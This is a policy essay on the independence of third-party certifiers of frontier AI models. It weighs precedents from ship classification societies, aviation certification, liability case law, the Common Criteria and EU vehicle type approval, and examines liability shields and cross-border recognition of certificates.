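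The largest open registries now do well by such measures. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, scores flags on 19 criteria, and MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark. Shipowners have an interest in praising the flags they use, but the criteria include official inspection records.

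The Panama Maritime Authority says Panama has regained the place it lost on the Paris white list. According to Porras (2026), in *Shipping 2026*, the registry shifted its focus in 2025 from enlarging its fleet to improving the fleet's quality. ISL reports that Panama's tonnage fell by 3.9% in a year while Liberia's grew by 6.1%. Stricter rules may have driven some owners away, but Panama also removed ships to help enforce Western sanctions. Chambers' *Shipping 2026* (2026) reports more than 650 such removals since 2019.

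The Paris authorities also rank classification societies, counting only detentions for which the society shares responsibility. They use a benchmark detention rate of 2%, and a society needs about 180 inspections in three years to reach the top band, even with no such detentions. Frontier AI would produce far too few audits for a ranking like this.

The European Union supervises classification societies more directly, under rules from 2009. The European Commission assesses each recognised society at least every two years. It can fine a society up to 5% of its average turnover from the work the rules cover, or withdraw its recognition. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a society, and a society may not depend substantially on a single company for its revenue. Applied to AI auditing, the revenue condition would exclude a start-up that earns most of its fees from one developer.

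In 2008 the Commission also began investigating whether IACS, the societies' own association, was keeping rivals out, because it had barred non-members from its technical working groups and withheld the background documents to its rules. IACS members classed more than 90% of the world's tonnage, so exclusion could seriously hurt a competitor. In October 2009 the Commission closed the case without finding that IACS had broken the law, after accepting its binding commitments to publish objective membership criteria, open its working groups and documents to outsiders, and set up an independent appeals board.

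The Indian, Croatian and Polish societies became full members within two years, and the Turkish one followed in 2023. The decision probably helped, though they might have qualified anyway. Poland's society had been a member until 2000, when IACS removed it after the loss of a ship it had classed. IACS had thus used its power to exclude societies to punish poor work and, the Commission suspected, to protect incumbents. An association of AI certifiers would need some way to expel bad members, and a newcomer from a smaller state would need a way to appeal if it were refused membership.

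### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Large states can certify leniently too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

Staff of the House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. They cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work said they had perceived undue pressure. Hadfield and Clark also blame a lack of money, noting that government inspectors had repeatedly warned before the crashes that the FAA's oversight was inadequate.

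The Boeing case involves all three routes to capture. Boeing paid the people who did the checking, they were its employees, and the FAA did not fully understand how powerful the software had become because Boeing had not explained this clearly. America's size let the FAA hire more engineers than any smaller state could, but it also meant the FAA was regulating a national manufacturer that was competing with Airbus.

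China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and Singapore and the European Union did so a day later. The FAA waited one more day, saying that it needed evidence linking the two accidents. The foreign authorities may have acted faster because Boeing was not a domestic company, but they had largely accepted the FAA's original certification and had not found the fault beforehand.

### Regulatory markets

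Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets" to make competition between private regulators useful. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each company would have to hire one of them but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because a regulator that missed the government's target would lose its licence. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be subject to such a system.

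The market could be international. In one of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems in different ways, and each country licenses only those whose methods it trusts. A company can then choose one regulator that several countries accept. A poorer country could rely on checks that richer countries had already supervised.

One argument for private oversight is that central regulators can themselves be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that a government AI regulator would face pressure from outside the technology industry as well, including from lawyers, teachers and doctors whose work AI threatens.

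The obvious objection is that companies would pick the easiest regulator and the others would relax their standards to win them back. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might collude with their clients to cheat on the government's goals. They answer that a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies, and that rivals would report one another's cheating.

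Whether this works depends mainly on how well the government can measure the outcome. Car accidents are frequent enough to expose a lax regulator within a year or two, but catastrophes are too rare. If a lax regulator raised the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years without one, and the regulator would appear to have a perfect record. For the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark would instead have an expert group judge the regulators' methods. That is sensible, but it brings back the problem of finding experts who don't depend on developers.

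Frontier AI may also have too few companies for regulators to compete over. Hadfield and Clark say that this competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three clients. Stein and colleagues found that in the nine industries they studied, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where a few firms dominated and the risks were critical.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, suggest that a government could admit a model to its market if the model had been checked by an independent verification organization licensed by any member of a "trusted network". Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this approach. This would help countries that can't assess models themselves, but it could also recreate the South Dakota problem. If ten states each had an independent 5% chance of licensing a lax verifier, there would be about a 40% chance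 that at least one did, and developers could all go there. The network would need to inspect its members' verifiers, much as ports inspect ships whatever their flag, and be willing to expel a member.

### Whether a state without a developer is freer

A smaller state has no frontier developer whose taxes, jobs and prestige it wants to protect. The grounding of the 737 MAX is the best evidence that this matters, but it is limited because Singapore lost little by grounding a few foreign aircraft, and China had trade disputes with the United States at the time.

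Developers can still offer such a state things it wants, such as investment. In July 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre near Narvik, in northern Norway, with the Norwegian industrial group Aker. A $2 billion investment is about 0.4% of Norway's yearly output and less than 0.01% of America's, so it attracts more attention in Oslo than it would in Washington. No public evidence suggests that the Narvik project has influenced how Norway regulates AI. But a minister hoping for a second data centre would have reason to worry about a harsh report from a Norwegian certifier.

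Developers can also withhold early access to models. Britain went without it for 17 days in September 2026 after a request from the White House, but a developer could decide on its own to deny early access to a certifier it disliked.

Trade pressure has the clearest record of influence. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, which fell mainly on American technology companies. Two days later, and one day before the first payments were due, Canada announced it would repeal the tax. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that favours stronger AI rules, cites a count of 260 complaints that ten technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries, with Canada among the main targets. It also blames an industry-dominated consultation for the failure of Canada's AI bill, C-27, although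 the immediate cause was the suspension of Parliament in January 2025.

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the repeal of the tax counts as capture only to the extent that the companies caused it. If the US government acted for its own reasons, the repeal was a result of coercion. Capture and coercion would both harm a certifier, and the rules that protect it from a developer's financial influence would not protect it from a tariff.

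A state without its own AI developer seems to face less everyday pressure to be lenient, but it is more exposed to deliberate pressure from Washington or a foreign developer. That pressure is easiest to apply when the same ministry licenses the certifier and seeks foreign investment. Separating those jobs would help, as would having several states license the certifier at once, because Washington or the developer would then have to win over all of them.

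## Liability when a certificate is wrong

A certifier pressed by a client or a government to be lenient has less reason to give way if a wrong certificate could cost it a lot. The third premise is that a wrong certificate would cost it a lot. Liability raises L, the cost of exposure, in the inequality p × F > q × L, which compares the profit from keeping a client with the risk of exposure. How much it raises L depends on who can sue, and in England and America most people harmed by a wrongly certified ship cannot sue the certifier.

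### Three legal routes

A developer can sue the certifier it hired for breach of contract. This compensates the developer for careless work but does little about leniency, because a developer that wanted an easy certificate won't complain about getting one. It can even encourage leniency if a developer threatens to sue over a certificate it was refused.

Someone outside the contract can sue the certifier for negligence, but must show that the certifier owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their loss. Most cases are decided on whether a duty existed, because a court that finds none need not consider whether the certifier was careless. Where a duty exists, people who had no say in choosing the certifier can be compensated, and a lenient certifier risks having to pay damages.

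Governments can also fine a certifier, withdraw its licence or prosecute it. These penalties are mainly meant to deter, although in some countries, including France, victims can claim damages in a criminal trial.

Liability can also make certificates more credible. A certifier that accepts liability risks its own money on its work, and a careless certifier should expect to lose money more often than a careful one. Buyers can't use liability to tell the two apart if the law shields every certifier equally.

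### Shipowners, cargo owners and buyers

In *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against a shipowner that had sued its certifier, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). The owner had converted a car ferry into a cruise ship, the *Sundancer*, and registered it in the Bahamas. In June 1984, less than two weeks after ABS certified it, the ship hit a rock off British Columbia. It could survive the flooding of any two of its thirteen watertight compartments, and only two flooded at first. But water spread through two holes in a bulkhead and through waste-water pipes that had no valves, and the ship sank at a pier. ABS had reported neither defect. The owner sued for $264 million; ABS had charged $85,000.

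ABS had issued the safety certificates on behalf of the Bahamas, whose law gave immunity to anyone doing such work in good faith. That immunity did not cover the class certificate, which the owner needed for insurance. The judges held that an owner can't treat a class certificate as a guarantee that the ship is sound, because the owner controls the ship and can't transfer the duty to keep it seaworthy to anyone else. They also thought the fee was too small to have been meant to cover such a large risk. The claim was about 3,100 times the fee, although the judges wrote seven hundred.

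On this reasoning, a frontier developer whose model caused a disaster could not make its auditor pay for the damage. That seems fair, since the developer built the model. The Bahamian immunity is more worrying because the shipowner's choice of flag allowed a small state's law to protect an American certifier in an American court.

The judges said that a third party who relied on the certificate would be in a different position. Two years later, English judges in the House of Lords heard such a case, *Rich & Co. v. Bishop Rock Marine Co* (1995), usually called the *Nicholas H* after the ship involved. The ship's hull cracked during a voyage in 1986. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), now called ClassNK, recommended dry dock and permanent repairs, but the owners chose temporary ones. The society let the ship sail on, and it sank with its cargo. The cargo's owner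 claimed $6 million, but an international convention, the Hague Rules, capped the shipowner's liability at $500,000. According to i-law, a legal information service, the cargo owner then sued the society for the remaining $5.5 million.

The judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless and still rejected the claim. Magrath (1995) reports in *Ship surveyor not liable to cargo owner* that the majority held that a society owes no duty of care to the owner of cargo aboard. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, reasoned that shipowners and cargo owners had already divided the risk under the Hague Rules and insured accordingly. Lord Lloyd dissented, as he thought it was an ordinary case of carelessness that destroyed someone's property. A commentator on Mondaq, a legal news site, called the majority's reasoning disappointing and anachronistic.

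On the assumed facts, the certifier showed the kind of leniency that people fear from AI auditors. The surveyor asked for an expensive repair, but the certifier gave way when the client preferred a cheap one. The cargo owner lost $5.5 million, and the certifier paid none of it.

NKK did have to pay in the Fifth Circuit's *Otto Candies, L.L.C. v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai Corporation* (2003). An American company agreed to buy the *Speeder*, a used Japanese ferry, on condition that NKK restored its lapsed class. In January 2000 NKK certified that the ferry had no outstanding defects. When it reached Alabama, a surveyor from ABS found a cracked hull, missing bilge pumps, corroded fuel connections that posed a severe fire hazard, and many other faults. The buyer spent $328,096 on repairs and recovered all of it from NKK.

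The buyer won because NKK knew that this particular company would use the certificate to decide whether to buy. The judges said that a certifier isn't liable just because it could foresee that people would rely on its work. Passengers, sailors, dockworkers, cargo owners and charterers cannot sue for negligent misrepresentation unless the certifier actually knew that the certificate was for their benefit.

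Applied to AI, this rule would protect a bank that asked for a certificate before buying a model, as long as the certifier knew about the bank. It would do little for people harmed by the model who had never heard of the certificate, though they bear most of the catastrophic risk.

### The *Prestige* and the *Erika*

Spain sued ABS over the tanker *Prestige*, which ABS had classed, seeking more than $1 billion in the Southern District of New York (*Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al*, 2010). It accused ABS of recklessness, meaning that ABS had ignored a serious risk it knew about. According to Hughes Hubbard, the law firm that represented ABS, the trial judge ruled that a classification society working for a shipowner could not be liable to a coastal state even for reckless certification.

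In *Reino de España v. The American Bureau of Shipping, Inc* (2012), the Second Circuit assumed, without deciding, that ABS owed Spain a duty not to be reckless, and found too little evidence that ABS had breached that duty. One of the ship's masters had sent a fax warning of its condition, but the judges thought this showed negligence at most, according to Block (2012), a lawyer who reviewed the case. So after nearly a decade of litigation, nobody knows whether a coastal state could win such a case in New York.

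French courts reached the opposite result over the *Erika*, which RINA had classed. In September 2012, less than a month after Spain's defeat, France's highest court upheld RINA's criminal conviction for pollution, along with those of the oil company Total and two men who owned or managed the ship. RINA was fined €175,000 and shared liability for about €200 million in damages. An oil-pollution treaty normally protects people who work for a ship from such claims, but the court found that RINA had lost this protection by being reckless.

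The two disasters were similar, but the legal cases differed. In France, a prosecutor had gathered the evidence and pollution through negligence was a crime, while Spain had to prove recklessness in a civil suit. A certifier's liability may therefore depend as much on where victims can sue as on how careful it was.

A lawsuit against RINA also led to the leading European ruling on immunity. In 2006 the *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98*, a ferry registered in Panama, sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa, where it is based. RINA argued that it had certified the ferry for Panama and so shared Panama's immunity as a state. In May 2020 the European Union's Court of Justice held that a private company could not claim this immunity unless it had exercised public powers. The court noted that RINA did technical checks for a fee under a commercial contract,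 but left the judges in Genoa to decide whether it had exercised such powers.

Under the ruling, if a smaller state delegates official AI audits to a private firm, that delegation alone will probably not protect the firm from foreign victims who sue it in Europe. The state could still pass a law like the Bahamian one, and courts elsewhere might apply it.

### Breast implants and a dam

Two German certifiers have faced claims on a larger scale. From 1997 to 2010 TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The company went bankrupt, which left its certifier as the obvious defendant able to pay damages.

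In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the company's business records, but that once it has evidence that a device may break the rules, it must do whatever is needed to find out. That year Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland because she had not shown that the certifier had any such evidence. In 2020 the same court accepted that certifiers can in principle be liable to patients. In 2021 a Paris appeal court, ruling on the same fraud, found TÜV Rheinland negligent and liable to women with the implants.

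In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of another certifier, TÜV SÜD, had declared the dam stable the year before. Before the declaration, one of its engineers predicted in an email that the mine's owner, Vale, would press the firm to sign even if the dam failed the calculations. Prosecutors charged sixteen people with homicide in 2020, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. The town and relatives of the dead also sued the German parent in Munich. TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. More than five years after the collapse, neither case had produced a final judgment.

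A homicide charge can frighten an engineer more than a lawsuit against the firm. Mondaq also describes a Greek negligence verdict against a classification society's technical director after the loss of the *Iron Antonis*. Personal liability of this kind doesn't depend on the certifier's wealth, but it could discourage good engineers from taking the job.

### Should the law shield certifiers?

The judges in *Otto Candies* made NKK pay but wanted liability kept narrow. They feared classification societies would otherwise refuse to survey old or damaged ships, which most need their advice. They also thought owners might take less care if someone else shared the blame, and that societies would pass the cost on in higher fees. *Classification Societies and Limitation of Liability*, a law review article, adds that claims like those over the *Erika* and *Prestige* can far exceed what a society owns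 or can insure. It proposes an international convention that would define the societies' duties and limit what they have to pay.

Small fees are a weaker argument against liability than they look, because whether a fee can cover a large loss depends on how likely the loss is. A home insurer charges perhaps a thousandth of a house's value and accepts the risk of paying for all of it. ABS's $85,000 fee would have covered the expected cost of a $264 million claim if fewer than one certificate in about 3,100 led to such a claim. But an AI auditor may have only three clients, too few to pool the risk as an insurer does across thousands of houses, so its fee would also have to pay for outside insurance.

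The worry about old ships applies to AI in a different form. An auditor facing unlimited liability might turn down the developer with the weakest safeguards, whose models most need examining. If the law requires an audit, a refusal pressures that developer to improve, which is partly the purpose of the requirement. But if every competent auditor refuses, the developer will either go unaudited or hire an auditor with nothing to lose from being sued.

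Most of these arguments support limiting liability more than granting complete immunity. European shipping law already limits liability for part of the risk. When a court makes an EU flag state pay for harm that a classification society caused, the state can recover the money from the society. For ordinary negligence, the state may agree to a cap, but the cap can't be lower than €4 million for death or injury, or €2 million for damaged property. A grossly negligent society has to repay the share of the damages that the court attributes to it.

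### Where deterrence stops

Few AI auditors could pay for damage on the scale that California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act treat as catastrophic. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the definitions in the state laws and the June 2026 draft of the federal bill largely match.

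Suppose an auditor charges a developer $3 million a year and is considering an extra safety check that would cost it $400,000. The check would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The auditor would save

r × min(D, K)

on average, where r is the reduction in risk, D is the damage and K is everything the auditor could pay, including its insurance. The table assumes that courts would always hold the auditor liable for the full damage.

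| Who benefits from the check | Most it could pay | Average saving, $1 billion disaster | Average saving, $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up auditor | $5 million | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Insured specialist | $50 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Large firm with many businesses | $2 billion | $1 million | $2 million |
| Everyone at risk | – | $1 million | $100 million |

The check is worth $1 million to the public even at the legal threshold, but the start-up and the specialist would lose money by doing it. Damages above $5 million for the start-up, or $50 million for the specialist, add no deterrent because the firm would already be bankrupt. The large firm would do the check, but if courts made it pay after only one disaster in three, its average saving at the threshold would fall to about $330,000 and it would skip the check too. Against a $100 billion disaster, even a $10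 million check would be well worth doing for the public, but no auditor in the table would gain by doing it.

A certifier's size therefore affects this premise as well as the certifier's independence. A firm like DNV has far more to lose than a new specialist, unless it puts its AI work into a subsidiary with few assets. That subsidiary would behave more like the start-up in the table, unless victims could recover damages from the parent company, as the Brumadinho claimants are trying to do.

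Requiring the specialist to buy $1 billion of insurance would help if an insurer would sell it. If the chance of a $1 billion judgment against the specialist were 0.1% a year, the insurance would cost at least $1 million, or a third of the specialist's fee. If the chance were 1%, it would cost $10 million, more than three times the fee.

### Liability in the new AI laws

California's SB 813 does not specify whether an auditor can be sued. Its liability clause, in GovBuddy's copy of the text, covers cases in which someone claims that an AI system harmed them. The fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The clause does not mention how well the developer did in the audit.

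A developer could use the audit to show that it had been careful, but if the audit had recommended a safeguard that the developer never built, the injured person could cite it against the developer. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight, because American courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, not just what most companies do. Their example is a tugboat owner who lost a case in 1932 for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none.

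A certifier could therefore steer a developer without facing any liability itself, because the developer takes a legal risk if it ignores a weakness the certifier has put in writing. This works for a foreign certifier too, even if no one recognises its certificate. But developers may then prefer auditors who write vaguely.

In California, ordinary law governs the auditor's own liability. The state's Supreme Court allows people to sue over financial loss from a careless report only if the report was meant to benefit them, a rule that the judges in *Otto Candies* quoted with approval. People with physical injuries may find it easier to sue. In 1969 a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in her new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

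Connecticut's pilot scheme goes further than SB 813 to help developers. According to AI Frontiers, certification by an approved IVO would help a company in court without protecting it entirely. If a careless IVO certifies an unsafe model, the certificate weakens the victims' case against the developer, so it matters more that the victims can sue the IVO.

The federal proposals protect the IVO instead. The June 2026 discussion draft made IVOs immune from claims over losses from a model they had audited, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The draft left claims against developers intact, and the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that it preserved product liability and other common-law remedies.

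The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would keep the liability shield. Under the U.S. House text, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines. That definition requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, so even gross carelessness wouldn't count.

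A victim would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The victim also could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request, so evidence like the Brumadinho email would be hard to get in time.

The shield covers only catastrophes, so people could bring ordinary lawsuits against an IVO over a $900 million accident in which nobody was hurt, but not over a $1.1 billion accident, even if the IVO had lied.

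An IVO could still lose its licence under the bill. The Commerce Department would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This could happen without a disaster, which is an advantage when disasters are rare. For a specialist with $50 million in assets and insurance, losing the licence might be almost as bad as losing a lawsuit. For a large firm with other businesses, the licence may be worth only a few million dollars, so the liability shield removes most of its potential losses. The bill would therefore weaken deterrence most for the certifiers that could best afford to pay damages.

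None of this is law yet. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month.

### Insurance as an alternative

If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, as AI Frontiers proposes, victims could collect from the insurer without showing that an auditor owed them anything. They would usually still have to prove their case against the developer, and the insurer would pay only up to the policy limit.

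Under a 1957 law, American nuclear operators are liable for an accident only up to the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar cap for AI developers that obtain certification. They acknowledge that a cap would not reduce the actual harm. It would also make the certificate extremely valuable, giving developers even more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

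Insurance could make certifiers more careful if the insurer commissioned the certificate. The certifier would know that the insurer was relying on its work, so the insurer could sue under the rule in *Otto Candies* as well as for breach of contract. Unlike most victims, an insurer has lawyers, technical staff and records of earlier claims.

### Suing a certifier in Oslo or Singapore

Suppose a Norwegian certifier wrongly approves an American model, and the model causes harm in California. An injured Californian could probably sue in California if the certifier had examined the developer there. Collecting the money would be harder, because Norwegian courts generally enforce a foreign judgment only if a treaty requires it or both sides agreed in writing to use that foreign court. Norway has no such treaty with the United States, and the victim would have no such agreement with the certifier.

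Singapore is somewhat more open to foreign judgments. Its courts let the winner of a foreign case bring a new claim based on the judgment if it is final and for a fixed sum. The certifier must also have been present in the foreign country or have accepted the authority of that country's courts. An office in San Francisco might be enough to count as presence. But Singapore's courts would not collect a foreign government's fine.

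The Californian could instead seize whatever the certifier owned in the United States, including fees that American developers owed it. This threatens a firm like DNV, which has a substantial American business, much more than a small firm that flies its auditors in from Oslo.

She could also sue in Norway, where the courts would accept a case against a company based there. They would probably apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, which is why the Brumadinho claimants have asked the Munich court to apply Brazilian law. If the FRONTIER Act had passed and the certifier held an American licence, an Oslo court might have to apply the Act's immunity, much as judges in New York applied Bahamian immunity.

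European victims could enforce a judgment more easily. Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and the EU countries enforce one another's civil judgments under the Lugano Convention, so a Norwegian court would enforce a German court's award against a Norwegian certifier. Treaties can also restrict where victims may sue. In 2008 a New York judge dismissed Spain's negligence claim over the *Prestige* oil spill because of the treaty on oil pollution (Spigener, 2008, *Spain Precluded from Bringing Oil Spill Case in U.S. Court*). Spain was later able to continue the case.

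The developer would have the least trouble collecting from the certifier, though it also has the least reason to object to a lenient certificate. Their contract could send disputes to arbitration, and Norway, Singapore and the United States all belong to a treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards.

Under ordinary law, the third premise is therefore weaker for harm in America when the certifier is based abroad. An American regulator or a large buyer could fix much of this problem by accepting a foreign certifier only if it agreed to be sued in American courts and kept insurance or a deposit in the United States. A smaller state could help by requiring its courts to enforce foreign judgments against certifiers it licenses, and by requiring those certifiers to carry a minimum amount of insurance. These terms would raise the certifier's costs, and a small firm might be unable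 to meet them without public money. A well-funded certifier could accept them voluntarily, which would give foreign buyers some reason to trust it even if they did not know it.

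## Recognition of certificates issued abroad

The fourth premise is that the certificate is recognized where the developer does business. A certifier in Oslo could be independent and ready to pay for its mistakes but still have no influence over a developer if nobody outside Norway accepted its certificate. "Recognition" can mean at least five different arrangements, and a certifier can have one without the others.

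Suppose the Oslo certifier has examined a Californian model, and an agency in Washington has to decide what to do with the result. The agency could accept the test report, using the certifier's measurements but reaching its own verdict. It could accept the certificate, and so adopt the certifier's verdict too. It could check the certifier's staff and methods and then accredit it to apply American rules, much as flag states authorise foreign classification societies to survey their ships. Or it could declare Norway's rules equivalent to its own, so that complying with Norwegian law would also satisfy American law. Insurers, banks and corporate buyers can rely on any certificate they trust without a decision by the agency.

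These arrangements give a certifier different amounts of power. If the US government accepts only test reports, it still decides whether a developer passes. An accredited certifier can fail a developer, but only for breaking an American rule. It can insist on a stricter test of its own only if a government or buyer accepts its standard. An equivalence decision may not help the certifier, since Norway could enforce its own rules through government inspectors.

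### The Common Criteria for security products

The closest precedent in computing is the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Around thirty governments have agreed to recognise certificates issued under it. Some members, including the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Canada and the United States, issue certificates, while others, such as Israel, only accept them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those of other members.

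A vendor writes down what its product is supposed to protect and how, or adopts a published set of requirements for that type of product. It then hires a licensed laboratory, which can be in another country. The laboratory studies the design, tests the product and looks for ways to break in. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which other members accept without repeating the tests. Norway's certification body is a government agency, while the Netherlands has relied on a private company.

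Members also check one another. Before a country can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members watch it certify a real product, and later reviews test whether it is still competent. An American or Chinese vendor can therefore go to a Dutch laboratory and get a certificate that counts in Japan, without the Dutch and Japanese authorities ever discussing the product.

Members have to recognise certificates only up to a set assurance level. The standard has seven levels, which measure how thoroughly a laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general cap to level 2 and kept the level 4 cap only for products tested against requirements that members had written together. One aim was to make results from different laboratories comparable. A Dutch laboratory can still carry out a much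 deeper examination, but members outside Europe don't have to give it any extra weight.

A similar arrangement for AI would probably start with tests that two laboratories can run in the same way, such as a fixed set of questions about biological weapons. It would be slower to cover judgements about a developer's managers or a model's internal workings, because examiners don't yet agree on how to make them. Other states might therefore be least obliged to accept a foreign certifier's most valuable work.

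Governments also kept the right to refuse a certificate when a product would protect classified information. The United States generally wants products for its national security systems tested against requirements that an American government programme has approved. A Norwegian certificate helps a vendor there only if the laboratory tested the product against those requirements.

Even a valid certificate does not oblige a government to let a product in. In 2020, Spain's certification body approved software for Huawei's 5G base stations at level 4. Two years later, American regulators banned new Huawei telecoms equipment on national security grounds. They objected to the Chinese government's possible influence over the company, a concern that no test of the software could have settled. A Chinese frontier developer with a valid certificate from Singapore could meet the same response.

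### Vehicle approval in the European Union

The European Union has gone further with cars. A manufacturer normally needs approval from only one national authority, and it can choose which. The authority has a sample vehicle tested and checks that the factory will keep building the same design. Once it grants a "type approval", every other member state must let matching vehicles onto its roads.

One authority's leniency can therefore affect the whole bloc. In 2016 German officials accused Fiat of fitting cars with software that switched off their emissions controls. Italy had approved the cars and insisted they were legal, and Germany had no power to withdraw an Italian approval. After this dispute and the larger Volkswagen scandal, the EU gave the European Commission power to test cars itself and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Member states must still accept one another's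 approvals, but they no longer depend entirely on the approving authority.

This system works for technology that the common rules already cover. They only partly covered Tesla's driver-assistance software, which can steer and brake while the driver supervises. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the software in April 2026. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) places the approval under a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. But the RDW also relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle rules. *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, from heise online, explains that this article lets a state approve technology that has no harmonised rules yet. Such an approval holds only in the state that grants it, unless other states choose to accept it. Ford had used the same article for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on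 motorways, according to the RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*.

The Dutch examination was substantial. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work, including over 1,000 test runs with the authority's own equipment on tracks and public roads. RDW also used Tesla's data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the software, and checked how the company had collected and analysed it. After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

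The RDW says it cannot always give the public details, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. But after a parliamentary debate in June, it reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging for common kinds of accident, but the distance is too short to tell us much about deaths. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion kilometres driven, so we would expect about 0.1 deaths over that distance with ordinary drivers.

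Other states recognised the Dutch approval gradually. A few member states had accepted it by mid-June, according to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), which had discussed the matter with Tesla and the RDW but was still undecided. By early December, nearly a dozen countries, most of them smaller member states, had approved the software, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

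France and Germany held out for longer. France was worried about speeding and about how well the car monitored its driver, and at first said it would oppose the software in its existing form. Under pressure from these and other countries, Tesla tightened the monitoring. It also lowered the maximum speed a driver could set from 50% above the limit to 10%, and dropped the name "Full Self-Driving". In October, Germany's transport minister backed fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France announced on 4 December that it would also vote in favour.

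The EU had not voted by that date. Traficom had expected a decision in October, but The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the Commission moved the meeting to 15 December. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the Dutch approval and those of the countries that followed it.

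Tesla could not rely on smaller states because of the population rule. The fifteen smallest members have about 14% of the EU's population, so they could meet the first condition without coming close to the second. Germany and France together have about a third of the population and could have blocked approval with a few allies.

Tesla made these changes because larger neighbouring states withheld recognition after the Netherlands had carefully examined and approved the software. The Dutch tests may also have led to earlier changes. The RDW says that the European version is not comparable to the American one, but it does not separate the changes its testers obtained from those that European rules already required.

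A frontier developer would have a similar reason to choose a smaller state for its first certificate. That state gains technical influence because other states start from its tests. But the developer can go to another authority if the state asks for too much, and larger states will demand the changes themselves if it asks for too little.

### Accreditation networks

National accreditation bodies have built a looser system that covers far more countries. The International Accreditation Forum connected the bodies that accredit certifiers, and a sister organisation, ILAC, connected those that accredit laboratories.

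To join a mutual recognition arrangement, a national accreditation body must show that it follows an international standard for accreditation. A team from other countries' accreditation bodies reviews its files, interviews its staff and watches it assess a certifier. If the team is satisfied, the members agree to treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. They repeat the review about every four years. An American buyer who trusts ANAB, the American accreditor, therefore has some reason to trust a certifier that Norway's accreditor has approved for the same standard.

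The network includes both China's and America's national accreditation bodies, so political rivalry does not rule out this kind of recognition. The network has lasted partly because its members agree only that a certifier is competent to apply a certain standard. Each government still decides whether a certificate under that standard has any legal effect.

Buyers don't always rely on the network either. BSI has three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, which it would not need if every client treated them as interchangeable. It may only want to reassure clients who prefer a familiar accreditation body, but a new certifier from a smaller state would need to do that even more.

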